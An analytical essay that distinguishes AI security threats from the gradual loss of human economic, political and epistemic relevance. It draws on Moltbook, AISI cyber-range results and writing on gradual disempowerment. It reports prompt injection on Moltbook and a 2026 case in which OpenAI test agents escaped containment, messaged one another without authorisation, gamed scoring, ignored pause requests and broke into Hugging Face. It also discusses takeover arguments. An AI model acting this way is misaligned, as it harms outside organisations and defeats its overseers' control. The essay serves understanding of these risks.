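# Human relevance under superhuman AI, and how losing it differs from a security threat

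## Being attacked and no longer being needed: two different worries

Superhuman AI is AI that outperforms the best people, either at one task or at nearly all tasks. Chess programs have been superhuman at a single task since the late 1990s. As AI moves towards being superhuman at nearly all tasks, two worries tend to come up together. One is that someone will attack the systems people rely on, by stealing credentials, leaking data or breaking in. Since 2026 the intruders have included AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks on their own with tools such as a web browser. The other worry is that people will stop mattering to how things turn out in work, in government and in finding out what is true, even if every system is secure and does what its owner wants. Writers on the subject call the slow form of this gradual disempowerment.

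People often confuse the worry about being attacked with the worry about no longer being needed, so they take reassurance about one as reassurance about both. But even if a company proves that nobody can break into its AI, its former employees may still never be needed again.

### Being needed, having a say, living well

Human relevance is how much outcomes depend on what people do, decide or refuse to do. It is economic when production requires people, political when running the state requires them, and epistemic when finding out and judging what is true requires them. It is easily confused with having a formal say and with living well.

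A pensioner with a comfortable income lives well and can vote, but no employer depends on her work, and national output would be the same if she did nothing for a month. A constitutional monarch lives better still and has a much greater formal say, since no bill becomes law without his signature. But convention obliges him to sign, so the laws would be the same whoever was monarch. A striking engineer at a power plant has no more formal say over energy policy than any other voter, and her strike pay may not cover the rent. But if she and her colleagues stay out long enough, the power goes off, so managers and ministers have to bargain with them.

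Now suppose the plant's owner installs a system that is superhuman at this one task, running the plant better than the best engineer. Nobody has broken into anything. The engineer keeps her vote and her legal right to strike, and a generous owner might keep paying her, but her strike would no longer put pressure on anyone.

Having a formal say and being relevant overlap somewhat. A vote changes outcomes as long as officials count it and obey the result, so the pensioner has some political relevance while parties compete for her support. People disagree about whether votes would still affect outcomes once a state no longer needed its voters' work or taxes.

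Relevance is easier to distinguish from living well. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) define permanent human disempowerment as a lasting loss of meaningful influence over civilisation's course, and they allow that it could happen while people survive and prosper. They add, plausibly, that handing tasks over is not yet a loss if people keep effective decision rights, ways of replacing the system, and institutions able to revise the arrangement. By that standard, an owner who can still call in trained engineers has only delegated the work, but taking it back becomes much harder once the last of those engineers has retired and no college teaches the trade.

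### What a security threat endangers

The US standards agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), keeps a glossary of official security terms. Most of its definitions of *threat* cover any circumstance or event that could harm an organisation, its assets or individuals through an information system, by unauthorised access, destruction, disclosure or modification of information, or denial of service. ASPR's *Appendix B*, a US government glossary, reproduces NIST's wording for a related term, "incident", which is an event that jeopardises the confidentiality, integrity or availability of a system or its information. Confidentiality means that only the right people can read the information, integrity means that nobody alters it without permission, and availability means that the system works when its users need it.

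A thief who copies the power plant's control-room plans breaches confidentiality. An intruder who changes a pressure setting damages integrity, and one who freezes the control screens takes away availability. Replacing the engineer does none of these things. The owner authorised it, the plans are safe and the screens work. A security audit could therefore find no problems even though the engineer can no longer gain leverage by striking.

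### Moltbook

The same website raised both worries in early 2026. Moltbook, a forum modelled on Reddit, opened on January 28 as a social network for AI agents, with people invited to watch. Most of its agents ran on OpenClaw, software that gives an agent access to its user's files and accounts. The founder said that AI had written all of the site's code to his design.

Within days the security firm Wiz found that the site's database lacked the setting that controls who can see which records. According to Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook*, strangers could read about 1.5 million agent keys, the secret strings that agents use to prove their identity to the site. They could also read about 35,000 email addresses and several thousand private conversations, some of which contained keys to unrelated services. This was a failure of confidentiality. Strangers could also rewrite any post, which put at risk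 the integrity of both the site and the agents that read it, since those agents might act on instructions planted in posts. Wiz first contacted the site's maintainer at 21:48 UTC on January 31, and the last fix was in place at 01:00 UTC on February 1. According to TechRadar's *Everything you need to know about Moltbook*, the site also went offline for a time and reset every key. On March 10 Meta confirmed that it had bought Moltbook.

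The forum had meanwhile unsettled people who knew nothing of the database. Agents appeared to debate their own consciousness, start a religion about crustaceans and declare humanity obsolete. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, described the unease best. In *Into the mist*, Clark (2026) compared the experience to walking in on a conversation among strangers, and predicted that large parts of the internet would come to feel that way. He wrote that people would feel "increasingly alone" there and would need "translation agents" to follow what was going on. He also asked what would happen once agents had their own currency and began offering people paid tasks. The questions about money and tasks concern economic relevance, and the need for translation agents concerns epistemic relevance, because people would know the conversation only through intermediaries they would have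 to trust to be loyal.

Roytburg (2026), in *Top AI leaders are begging people not to use Moltbook*, quotes the computer scientist Andrej Karpathy on both subjects. He first called the site "the most incredible sci-fi takeoff-adjacent thing" he had seen recently. After trying such agents himself, he called it "a dumpster fire" and warned people not to run the software on their own computers. His later criticism was about passwords and private data, and it did not withdraw his earlier remark, which was about what agents might become among themselves.

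People may have been less absent from the conversation than it appeared. The database that Wiz accessed listed about 17,000 human owners for the 1.5 million registered agents, or 88 agents per person, and the site had no way to distinguish an agent from a person using a script. *When Agents Talk* (2026) describes how owners wrote the files that set an agent's beliefs, tone and topics, sometimes precisely and sometimes leaving the agent a lot of freedom.

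Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, tried to measure how much humans influenced the agents' posting on Moltbook. OpenClaw agents wake on a timer, typically every four hours or more, check the site and decide whether to post. An agent that nobody prompts should therefore post at fairly even intervals, while an owner who tells it to post immediately makes the intervals less even. For each of 9,838 agents with at least five posts, Li divided the standard deviation of the gaps between posts by their average length. Li classified agents with a ratio below 0.5 as autonomous (15.3%) and those with a ratio above 1.0 as human-influenced (54.8%). The rest were unclear. None of six viral themes began with a clearly autonomous agent.

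Timing is only a proxy for human involvement, since an owner can schedule spam at perfect intervals and an agent on a faulty server will post erratically without anyone's help. Li found no link between timing and two other signs of human involvement, promotional wording and the profile of the owner's account. Li takes this to mean that the signs measure different things. That may be right, but it leaves most of the evidence for the method coming from one natural experiment, a 44-hour shutdown after which owners had to log their agents back in by hand. In the first six hours after the shutdown, 87.7% of the accounts that posted were irregular posters, against 36.9% overall, as one would expect if irregular posters had attentive owners. The exact percentages are uncertain, but the direction of the difference seems right, particularly since other work supports it.

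De Marzo, Marin and Garcia (2026), in *Collective Behavior of AI Agents*, counted about 185,000 active agents on Moltbook, far fewer than the site had registered. Their activity followed many of the statistical patterns of human forums, such as a few posts drawing most of the attention. *Form Without Function* (2026) found little substance behind these patterns. Agents hardly ever argued, and votes carried little signal. When the site's operators changed a hard rule in the agents' instructions, the agents' behaviour changed overnight. By the definition above, human relevance on Moltbook was high, because what happened there depended heavily on what owners wrote and what the operators allowed.

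The exposed keys were only a security problem, and would have been just as dangerous on a site full of people. The figure of 17,000 owners matters to both worries. It is reassuring about relevance, because people were steering the agents far more than the screenshots implied, but it is bad news for security, because one person could pose as a crowd. Clark's essay was mainly a forecast about the future internet, when agents may need less steering, so neither figure refutes it. Moltbook is also weak evidence for that forecast, since the agents there had not taken over any work that people depended on.

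The hole in the database could be repaired because somebody owned the database, everyone agreed on how it should have behaved, and Wiz could test whether each fix had worked. The first fix left posts open to editing, so the maintainer had to go back. Agents talking without people was not a fault of this kind, because it was the advertised purpose of the site and the owners had sent their agents there by choice. Better information about who was doing the talking calmed the alarm in February. If a later forum really did run without people, there would be no fault in the code to correct, and a patch could at most make the forum safer for the agents.

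Some security problems also remained after the patch. Tran (2026), in *Lessons from Moltbook*, identifies two: doubtful identities and prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in a text so that an agent reading it obeys them. Tran cites an assessment that flagged 506 such attacks in the site's first 72 hours. These attacks connect the worry about security to the worry about no longer being needed, because an attacker who controls someone's agent can shape which sources it treats as credible and which options it presents. The more a person leaves to the agent, the more control the attacker gains over that person's judgement. Human involvement also affects security. According to Wiz, AI coding tools do not yet account for access controls on a developer's behalf, so the missing setting was the kind of error that careful human review still catches.

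### Misuse, accident and structure

Older terms for AI risk help to place the two worries. In 2019 analysts mostly divided the risks into misuse, where people use a system unethically or maliciously, and accident, where a system behaves in ways nobody intended. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, objected that both categories cover only the last step before the harm, and added a structural perspective. Structural harm comes from incentives and competition, and requires no attacker or malfunction. Their example is the European railways before the First World War. Interlocking timetables forced governments into fast, all-or-nothing decisions to mobilise, which on one contested reading helped to bring on the war, although the trains ran as intended and nobody misused them. They listed labour displacement among the possible structural harms of AI, if AI makes it ever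 more attractive to replace workers with capital.

Zwetsloot and Dafoe also supplied a practical test, which is to ask whether the danger would shrink much if one person behaved differently. One person could have prevented the Moltbook breach by switching on one setting. The danger of displacement would mostly remain, because a firm that keeps its staff out of principle may lose business to a rival that doesn't. They compare this kind of danger to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask why the slope became so steep than who set it off.

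Real cases rarely fit neatly into one category. In 2018 an Uber self-driving car killed someone whom its sensors had detected in time to brake. The accident had a structural cause. Engineers were under pressure to impress a new chief executive, and they had switched off the emergency brake because they feared that an oversensitive one would make the car compare badly with competitors' cars. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, by Whittlestone and a co-author, concludes that structure is primarily a perspective one can take on any risk, so it makes little sense to ask what share of AI risk is structural. One of the two went further in the comments, writing that when things go wrong the cause is often a mixture of bad intent, incompetence and incentives, and that sorting cases by which one "mostly" applies adds confusion.

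The choice of term also affects who gets blamed. In *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy*, Krueger (2023) complained that "accident" excuses developers who should have known better. Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, replied that "structural" sounded to him like the term that excuses everyone, since people readily blame Boeing for the 737 MAX accidents. Krueger accepted this point about rhetoric but still objected that talk of accidents suggests developers need only take more care, when their incentives push them to take less.

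The objection about mixture is correct. Moltbook, for example, combined a careless omission, a rush to publish and spammers in one episode. The two worries still differ, because the distinction depends on authorisation rather than motive. A security threat requires someone or something to act on a system without permission, whereas people can lose relevance through a long series of steps, each of which the responsible person approved. Some of the people who approve these steps may have bad motives, such as an employer who wants above all to be free of strikes, but the steps are still authorised. The table compares typical cases, and every row has exceptions. Some spies stay in a network for years, and a single mass dismissal can be very visible.

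| | Security threat | Loss of human relevance |
|---|---|---|
| **Cause** | Access, alteration or disruption without authorisation | Authorised choices to use AI in place of people, often under competitive pressure |
| **Speed** | Often minutes to days | Usually gradual; faster if AI becomes superhuman at nearly all tasks |
| **Visibility** | Often hidden at first, plain once someone finds it | Each step is visible, the total is hard to measure |
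| **Who is harmed** | Mostly identifiable users, owners and third parties | Anyone whose work, consent or judgement others used to need, including people who live well |
| **Fault** | Usually an attacker, a careless operator or both | Often no single party |
| **Reversibility** | Operators can close holes and reset keys; nobody can recall leaked data | Good while people keep decision rights, skills and replacements; poor afterwards |
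| **Type of remedy** | Patches, access controls, testing, prosecution | Shared rules and institutions, since one party's restraint changes little |

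## The case for putting security first

People who put security first see the fact that security problems can be fixed as a reason to prioritize them, not as a sign that they matter less. Moltbook's maintainer closed the hole in the site's database within hours, but nobody knows how to restore people's influence once their work and consent have stopped mattering. Attacks already do damage that officials can count, and engineers know how to prevent much of it, so work on security produces definite results. A single breach of a critical system could also end human influence far faster than a gradual decline would. And if people cannot secure the systems through which they act, they will lose their place in those systems even if the law guarantees it.

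### Target, tool and actor

Sometimes the attacker wants the AI itself, or keys to it like those exposed at Moltbook. A model's weights, the numbers that training produces, are more valuable to an attacker than keys. Anyone with suitable computers can copy and run them. A company can't disable a stolen copy the way Moltbook's operators could cancel every key, and the thief could try to train the safeguards out of it.

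Attackers can also use AI as a tool. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) disclosed one such case in November, after the company detected suspicious activity in mid-September. According to SecureWorld's *Anthropic* (2025), hackers manipulated Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, into automating 80–90% of an operation against about 30 organisations, including technology and finance companies, chemical manufacturers and government bodies. Anthropic attributed the campaign "with high confidence" to a Chinese state-sponsored group. Although AI did most of the work, the people behind the campaign wanted the break-ins, so they were still attackers in the usual sense.

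In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, though no person wanted them to. OpenAI was running several models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which an agent must find and exploit a weakness in a piece of software. It had reduced the models' safeguards for the test and meant to keep them off the internet. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) recounts that agents got out anyway, left one another messages on a shared server and looked for answers elsewhere. On July 10 one of them collected 14 working credentials for Hugging Face. By July 12 agents had administrator-level access to several of Hugging Face's computing clusters and were taking more credentials from machines in four regions. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert on July 19, staff connected it to Hugging Face the next day, and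 OpenAI announced its involvement on July 21.

Hugging Face was therefore both an AI target and the victim of an AI actor, although the agents took credentials and a limited amount of private data, which are easier to recover from than stolen weights. Fortune (2026) quotes Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's own account, as concluding that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" but had been mapping out what it could do. The Star's *When AI goes rogue*, a reprinted New York Times article, reports that Anthropic reviewed its own systems after the OpenAI incident and found that its models had also broken into three outside organisations.

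### Harm that officials can count

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) received 1,831 reports of cyber attacks in the year to August 31, 2026, according to ITPro's *AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had*. Victims needed its support in 337 cases, 80 of which were nationally significant. These figures include attacks made without AI, so they don't measure AI's share of the problem. That share seems to be growing. ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* reports that the NCSC heard of more AI-assisted attacks in November 2026 than in the previous six months combined, though some of the increase may be due to victims getting better at recognising when AI was involved.

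One attack that month hit the Department for Work and Pensions, which pays British benefits and state pensions. On November 27 the department announced disruption to its online services, and it later confirmed an attack. On November 30 the prime minister, Andy Burnham, told a parliamentary committee that AI tools appeared to have enabled it. IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears* cautions that his statement was not the result of a completed forensic investigation. Payments continued and the department had no evidence of lost customer data, but the attack stopped some claimants from attending appointments or reporting changes in their circumstances.

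Nobody can produce comparable figures for lost relevance, because no office records, for example, when a strike by power-plant engineers stops worrying anyone. This gives the security case a real advantage for a minister dividing a budget, who can check next year whether the money spent on security helped. But how easily a harm can be measured is a poor guide to how large it is. People lose relevance through authorised decisions, which generate no incident reports, so a government that ranks dangers by incident reports will put the loss of relevance last however far it has gone.

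### What the British tests measured

Incident counts also cover only what has already happened. Some of the best evidence on how AI capabilities are changing comes from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that builds simulated company networks and has models attack them. One of these networks, "The Last Ones", has four subnets and, according to AISI, about 20 machines. A full attack takes 32 steps, from first exploration to control of the whole network, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Anthropic's Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the attack in April 2026. Mythos Preview completed 22 steps on average, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, completed 16.

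| Published | Simulated network | Model | Runs that reached the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 |
| May 2026 | The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 |
| May 2026 | The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| May 2026 | Cooling Tower (industrial systems) | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 |
| December 2026 | Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
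| December 2026 | Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 |
| December 2026 | Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

The May results come from AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, which also estimates a trend from a separate set of shorter tasks. AISI timed human experts on over a third of these tasks and had experts estimate the rest. It then worked out how long a task, in human time, each model could complete with 80% reliability, and got 16 minutes for Claude Sonnet 4.5. In November 2025 AISI estimated that this length was doubling every 8 months, but by February 2026 it had cut the estimate to 4.7 months. The revision raised the implied growth from almost threefold a year to almost sixfold.

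Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat the faster trend too, but it is hard to tell by how much. Only six of the tasks take a person eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview completed all six every time, so the test could not measure the task length at which its reliability would drop. The earlier trend is more robust, since leaving out any one model keeps the 4.7-month estimate between 4.1 and 5.0 months.

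AISI spent five months building Zero Energy to be much harder than The Last Ones, with help from the security company SpecterOps, and did not deliberately plant a way in. On December 1, less than eight months after The Last Ones was first completed, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that both models had solved the network. Anews' *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's toughest cyber test in just 5 hours* (2026) quotes AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, who wrote that he had expected it "to hold for a lot longer". The median GPT-6.2 Astra run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). At that price, an attacker could make thirty attempts, one for each target of the 2025 espionage campaign, for about $5,000.

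Several conditions made the test easier than a real attack. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards. The network had automated protection but nobody watching it, and a standard Windows defence was off because it did not work well with the simulation. A setup error also let the models start further inside the network than AISI intended, although Mathur notes in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that they still had no login credentials. Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, said the result was not evidence that a model could evade a capable security team. But he also thought the simulated network might be more secure than many real ones, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*.

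The absence of safeguards is the least reassuring of these conditions, because safeguards may not protect anyone for long. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it without its developer's supervision. On The Last Ones, the open-weight GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which is less than seven months older. DeepSeek's V4-Pro lagged further behind. If GLM's gap is typical, a model with GPT-6 Astra's abilities and no enforceable safeguards could be available in 2027.

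### Could one breach end human influence?

Nate Soares, who co-wrote a book arguing that AI superhuman at nearly all tasks would kill everyone, thinks the July break-in points towards something much worse. Interviewed for the New York Times article, he argued that the agents had shown a willingness to "grab useful resources" when this served their purposes. In July the resource was internet access, but later it might be energy, computing power, or trusting people whom an agent could enlist to help it escape or copy itself. Soares said this eventually leads to AI taking over, though he granted that "we're not there yet".

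If he is right, the difference in speed is a strong reason to put security first. If a society replaces its workers over twenty years, people can use elections and strikes to change course, at least at the beginning, while a takeover might leave no time to respond. A danger of this kind could deserve more attention than a slower but more likely one, since nobody can learn from it afterwards.

The events of July 2026 support part of this argument. The agents went from finding credentials to controlling clusters in about two days. OpenAI's staff could have stopped the runs at any time, but the people in charge did not know what was happening. The company rebuilt the shared server, on July 8 according to the timeline, and cleared the agents' messages. Agents had a new message board running by that same day.

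The events after July 19 give Soares's argument less support. OpenAI began stopping the runs that day and later quarantined the weights of the model mainly responsible. Nothing in the company's account suggests that the agents could have prevented this. The agents also coordinated poorly. Some blocked others' work and ignored requests to pause. Many already had the correct answer to their task but kept attacking Hugging Face because they wrongly believed that the scoring program also checked how they had found it, so days of intrusion gained them nothing. AI that breaks into a company to pass a test is capable of part of what Soares fears. To make the loss permanent, it would also have to keep what it took while people tried to switch it off.

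Security agencies mostly make a more modest case. In *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), the NCSC judges that AI is unlikely to change what hostile actors want but highly likely to increase their speed, scale and efficiency. This case is better supported, and it gives security a strong claim on money and attention now. It doesn't show that security matters more than human relevance in the long run, because faster and more efficient espionage is still espionage, which states and companies have survived for decades. A count of 1,831 attacks also provides almost no evidence about the probability of an attack from which nobody recovers.

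### Known remedies and who is in control

Most attacks succeed through familiar weaknesses, and there is a checklist for defending against them but no equivalent for keeping a workforce necessary. According to ITPro's account of the NCSC's annual figures, 88% of incidents at large organisations came through public-facing applications, phishing, misuse of valid accounts or remote services. After the Zero Energy result, Haigh advised taking unneeded systems off the internet, repairing weaknesses within hours, keeping tested backups and protecting administrators' accounts. He acknowledged that none of this was new, and said that the necessary tools and standards "already exist".

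Organisations often know the remedy but do not apply it. Richard Horne, who heads the NCSC, blamed "years of technical debt" for the gaps that AI has exposed. OpenAI had the expertise but still missed what was happening. In late May, one of its teams saw agents leaving messages and reaching the internet, but the leaders who handled a security incident on July 5 did not understand what this meant. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) lists this as one of several failures to act on warnings. The agents also used previously unknown flaws at Hugging Face, and even fast patching cannot fix a flaw before someone discovers it. The claim that remedies are known is therefore much stronger for ordinary attacks than for the most capable AI.

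The remaining argument is that people are relevant to an outcome only if nobody else changes their decision before it takes effect. Suppose a benefits officer approves a claim and an intruder changes the record before the payment goes out. The officer still has her job, training and legal authority, but the intruder has decided the claim. The same would be true of a minister whose orders someone could rewrite, or of voters whose ballots someone could alter. Burnham made a similar connection when he used the attack on the benefits department to argue that "humans must always retain control over AI systems".

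This shows that human relevance requires some security, but it is weaker support for putting security first. People have kept their roles in insecure systems for decades, and the benefits department went on paying pensions during the attack. Security has to be good enough that intruders rarely decide the outcome, which is a much lower standard than keeping every intruder out. Beyond that level, more spending on security protects data and money but adds little to the officer's influence over claims.

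### Breaches that accumulate

The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh has proposed an account in which security failures are part of a slow danger, whereas the discussion so far has treated only lost relevance as slow. She contrasts decisive risks, in which AI causes one abrupt catastrophe, with accumulative ones, in which many less severe harms weaken economic and political systems until those systems can no longer absorb a shock. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, summarises her "perfect storm" scenario, which combines manipulation by AI assistants, insecurity (including digital attacks, biological threats and people's difficulty in knowing what is true), surveillance and the erosion of trust, economic destabilisation, and violations of rights.

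None of these harms would bring down a state alone, but they might combine, with each leaving it less able to deal with the next. The British benefits department can illustrate how, although nothing so serious happened there. Repeated attacks could lead staff to check every claim by hand. If AI then put many people out of work at once, the slower department would face far more claims, and unpaid claimants would have good reason to distrust the next official announcement. A false message about cancelled payments would spread more easily among them.

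On this account, a breach can matter even after engineers have repaired it, because it has used up some trust and spare capacity. That is a better reason to worry about routine attacks than the chance that one becomes a takeover. But it is an awkward argument for putting security first, because digital attacks are only part of one of Kasirzadeh's five groups of harm, and a government that dealt with them alone would leave the rest to accumulate. Her scenario also ends with society in ruins, whereas in gradual disempowerment people can become irrelevant to institutions that run very well. After a collapse, human labour might even matter more than it did before, though in a much poorer world.

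Jedlička's main objection is that Kasirzadeh includes only feedback that makes things worse. In her scenario societies slide towards catastrophe without serious opposition, although people usually notice what is happening to them and organise against it. The reaction to the November attack fits his objection, since within days the government had ordered an investigation, an expert-led review and a rapid assessment of other departments' defences. But reactions can also speed a collapse, as in Jedlička's own example of a bank that fails because enough customers believe it is failing and withdraw their money. Whether breaches accumulate probably depends on whether institutions repair and learn faster than attackers return. Horne's complaint about technical debt suggests that many organisations have been learning slowly.

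### An intruder that nobody sent

The July break-in at Hugging Face is the most striking case for putting security first, and also the hardest to classify. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, avoids the security term "threat modelling" because it implies a threat actor, and some AI risks have no clear one. The break-in still meets the definition of a security threat based on authorisation, since the agents entered Hugging Face's systems without permission. But the usual defences assume an outsider with a purpose, who can be deterred, prosecuted or shut out. OpenAI had started these agents and supplied their computing power. It also found that training had reinforced their habit of probing the systems around them, which may have contributed to the break-in.

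OpenAI identified four patterns behind the incident: cheating for reward, persistence at tasks that seemed impossible, unauthorised communication, and a tendency for agents to adopt one another's goals. Of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board, 93% came from a group of 198 that no OpenAI model had solved. CyberScoop's *OpenAI* reports that the company considered the incident as much a failure of alignment (getting the agents to do what OpenAI wants) as of security. This creates a dilemma for proponents of the security-first view. If the July incident counts as a security failure, then security includes the problem of making AI want the right things, and Soares, for one, thinks that researchers have not yet worked out how to do that. Proponents can then no longer claim that the remedies are known. If the incident does not count, they can still make that claim, but they lose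 their best evidence that a breach could one day escape human control.

A simpler limit of this view is that even perfect security would not keep the benefits officers or the power plant's engineer in their jobs. Once AI had replaced the officers, nobody would be left to refuse an order they thought cruel.

Some of the security staff may be gone as well. In response to the events of July, OpenAI called for safeguards that work "at the speed of the AI agents themselves", and the NCSC wants organisations to close weaknesses within hours. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy was short enough to fit overnight between two working days. An organisation facing attackers that fast has good reason to let AI decide what to block and which systems to shut down, without waiting for a person to agree. AISI's test included no human defenders, so it could not measure how much they would have helped.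 If human defenders prove to help very little in later tests, companies will have a sound security reason to stop using people to defend their systems.

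## The case that losing relevance is the deeper danger

A company may sensibly let AI defend its network because people react too slowly, but it then needs fewer people. Those who see lost relevance as the deeper danger worry about where millions of such decisions lead. In their view, companies, governments and cultures have served people fairly well largely because they could not run without people. Making AI secure and obedient might even speed up the loss of relevance, since employers have more reason to replace staff with a system they can trust. People also deal with every other problem, including security breaches, by working, voting, paying and refusing to cooperate, so they would have no way to fix anything if those actions no longer affected outcomes.

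### Christiano's whimper and Critch's production web

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, gave an early version of the idea in *What failure looks like* (2019). He doubted that a catastrophe would begin with a malicious AI surprising its makers. He expected trouble from the difference between goals that are easy to measure and those that aren't. A campaign that wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many messages and keep the one that works, but Bob can't learn by trial and error whether Alice would help build the society he wants. Machine learning makes trial and error far more powerful, so institutions would get much better at achieving whatever goals they can measure. Police forces would reduce complaints, eventually by suppressing them. Investors would own shares in ever more profitable companies, while their advisers manipulated them into believing their money was changing the world.

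For a while people would notice such failures and choose better measures. As the systems became more complex, choosing those measures would also require AI trained on measurable goals. Christiano thought people might never all agree that things had gone wrong, partly because they really would be getting richer for a time. He called this "going out with a whimper". He also described a "bang", in which AI systems that seek influence behave well until people could no longer recover if many of them failed together. The trigger might be a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack. A less dependent society might have survived the same attack.

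In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Christiano explained why people could not take back the work they had delegated to AI. He imagined AI systems equivalent to 100 billion employees. By then, people would have no other way to get the work done, and the AI systems could stop them from trying to take it back.

Andrew Critch, another AI safety researcher, focused more on competition between the owners of AI. In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like* (2021) ("multipolar" means that many actors are powerful rather than one), he imagined software that advises managers and turns out to do nearly all their work. Companies that don't use it fall behind. Mostly automated firms in materials, construction and utilities begin trading with one another, forming a "production web" that needs nothing from anyone outside it. The staff leave with generous retirement packages. Goods are so cheap that nobody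 can prove in court that consumers have been harmed. Board members can't tell whether their companies are serving people or only appeasing them, and by the time people are certain, they depend on the companies too heavily to shut them down.

Critch then changed the details of the story, but each version ended the same way. In one, the software replaces engineers before managers. In another, banks keep up with the automated firms and governments demand detailed reports, but some countries relax their rules to attract business, and stricter ones have to follow or lose importance. He compared this to a group walking to a restaurant. If one walker gets distracted, she soon catches up, and it hardly matters who is in front. Competition keeps automation on course in a similar way, because customers leave any firm that slows down. Critch concluded that correcting or shutting down one company's AI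 might not be enough, and that changing the direction of the whole group might even be easier.

Three stories by one author can't show that real competition would end the same way. Christiano and Critch also both assume that something is wrong with the AI. Christiano describes what happens if researchers fail to make AI try to do what its users want, and Critch's companies pursue opaque objectives that are left over from training and that no owner chose.

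### Why shops sell coffee

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues tried to make the case without that assumption in *Gradual Disempowerment* (January 2025). A shorter version, *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*, followed in July at ICML, a leading machine-learning conference. In their account, AI may improve in small steps, and each system may do exactly what its user asked.

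They make six claims. The first is that economies, states and cultures are now fairly well aligned with people, meaning that they mostly produce what people want, though nothing guarantees that they will continue to. The second is that this alignment has two sources. People steer these systems deliberately, for example by voting or choosing what to buy. The systems also depend on people's work and thinking, which tends to make them serve people without anyone having to plan it. The authors call this second source implicit alignment and consider it the more important one.

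Their example is a cup of coffee. In a rich country almost anyone can buy one, thanks to farmers, agricultural scientists, logistics workers and baristas, most of whom act out of self-interest. None of them has to care about the buyer. They serve her because she has money, which comes mainly from doing work that other people find useful. If AI did her job more cheaply, along with nearly everyone else's, the supply chain could run better than ever, but she would no longer be a customer unless she had income from somewhere else.

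Kulveit and colleagues point out that consumer spending makes up about 70% of US national output and that the labour share, the part of national income paid for human work, has stayed near 60% for over a century. So people have been on both sides of most transactions, as buyers and as workers. The labour share's stability through a century of mechanisation is also a good reason to doubt that it will collapse now. They reply that earlier machines took over narrow tasks. A calculator does the arithmetic, but somebody still has to know which sum to do, and AI can increasingly work that out too. Economists' models of wages give different results for how far this would go.

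The third claim is that people lose both kinds of control as the systems rely on them less. The power-plant engineer's strike lost its force this way. Similarly, an industry that many would be ashamed to work in could hire capable AI workers instead of people.

Societies already look after many people whose work they don't need, including pensioners with comfortable incomes. But these pensioners live among workers who expect to grow old themselves, some of whom are their children. They show that people can do well without being needed in a society that needs most of its members, which is much weaker evidence about a society that needs almost none of them. As the paper acknowledges, nobody has seen such a society, so implicit alignment is equally hard to refute or confirm.

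### Pressure to replace people at work

The authors identify several economic pressures to replace people with AI. The most familiar is competition. If AI makes better and faster decisions about investments and suppliers, a firm that insists on having people check each one will lose business to firms that don't. A human expert also takes years to train, whereas a company can run another copy of an AI system for the cost of the computing power. Finally, anyone who hires a person has to deal with minimum wages, safety standards, social security contributions and income tax, and in early 2025 the authors saw few equivalents for AI.

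The fourth pressure can begin before any AI is good enough to do the job. When people expect AI to take over a trade, students avoid the trade and firms stop teaching it. The resulting shortage of skilled people gives employers another reason to buy AI. For example, a college that closes its course for power-plant engineers because it expects AI to replace them makes that replacement more likely.

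*Gradual disempowerment*, an overview by the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, describes how losing relevance might feel to those in charge. The first firms to adopt AI gain influence, which encourages their competitors to copy them. Later, a board tries to overrule its AI, and the share price plummets because the AI's strategy was much better. The board still has its legal powers, but using them costs shareholders money. The example is awkward for both sides because directors who stop overruling the AI are doing their job well while becoming irrelevant.

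The fourth of the six claims is that AI would also serve bad incentives more effectively. Markets have no built-in ethics, so where buyers or investors already reward something harmful, more capable workers will supply more of it. AI that does what its owner wants might competently carry out profitable but cruel plans that people sometimes refuse to carry out or do badly.

### Ideas that no longer need human carriers

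Kulveit and colleagues apply similar reasoning to culture, by which they mean beliefs, customs and values as well as art and media. They treat ideas as competing to be copied. Some, such as recipes and ways of settling disputes, spread because they help the people who adopt them. Others spread by exploiting human weaknesses and harm the people who adopt them. Until now every idea has needed human carriers, which has limited the damage. A community whose beliefs led it to neglect its harvests or defences would tend to lose out to its neighbours, and the beliefs would usually disappear with it. Many harmful customs survived, often because they also brought some benefit, but the most destructive ones rarely lasted.

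That limit weakens once AI can create ideas, pass them on and choose among them. An ideology could then keep spreading while its believers suffered or died out. The notes in *thoughts on gradual disempowerment* are otherwise sceptical of the paper, but they do not dismiss this point.

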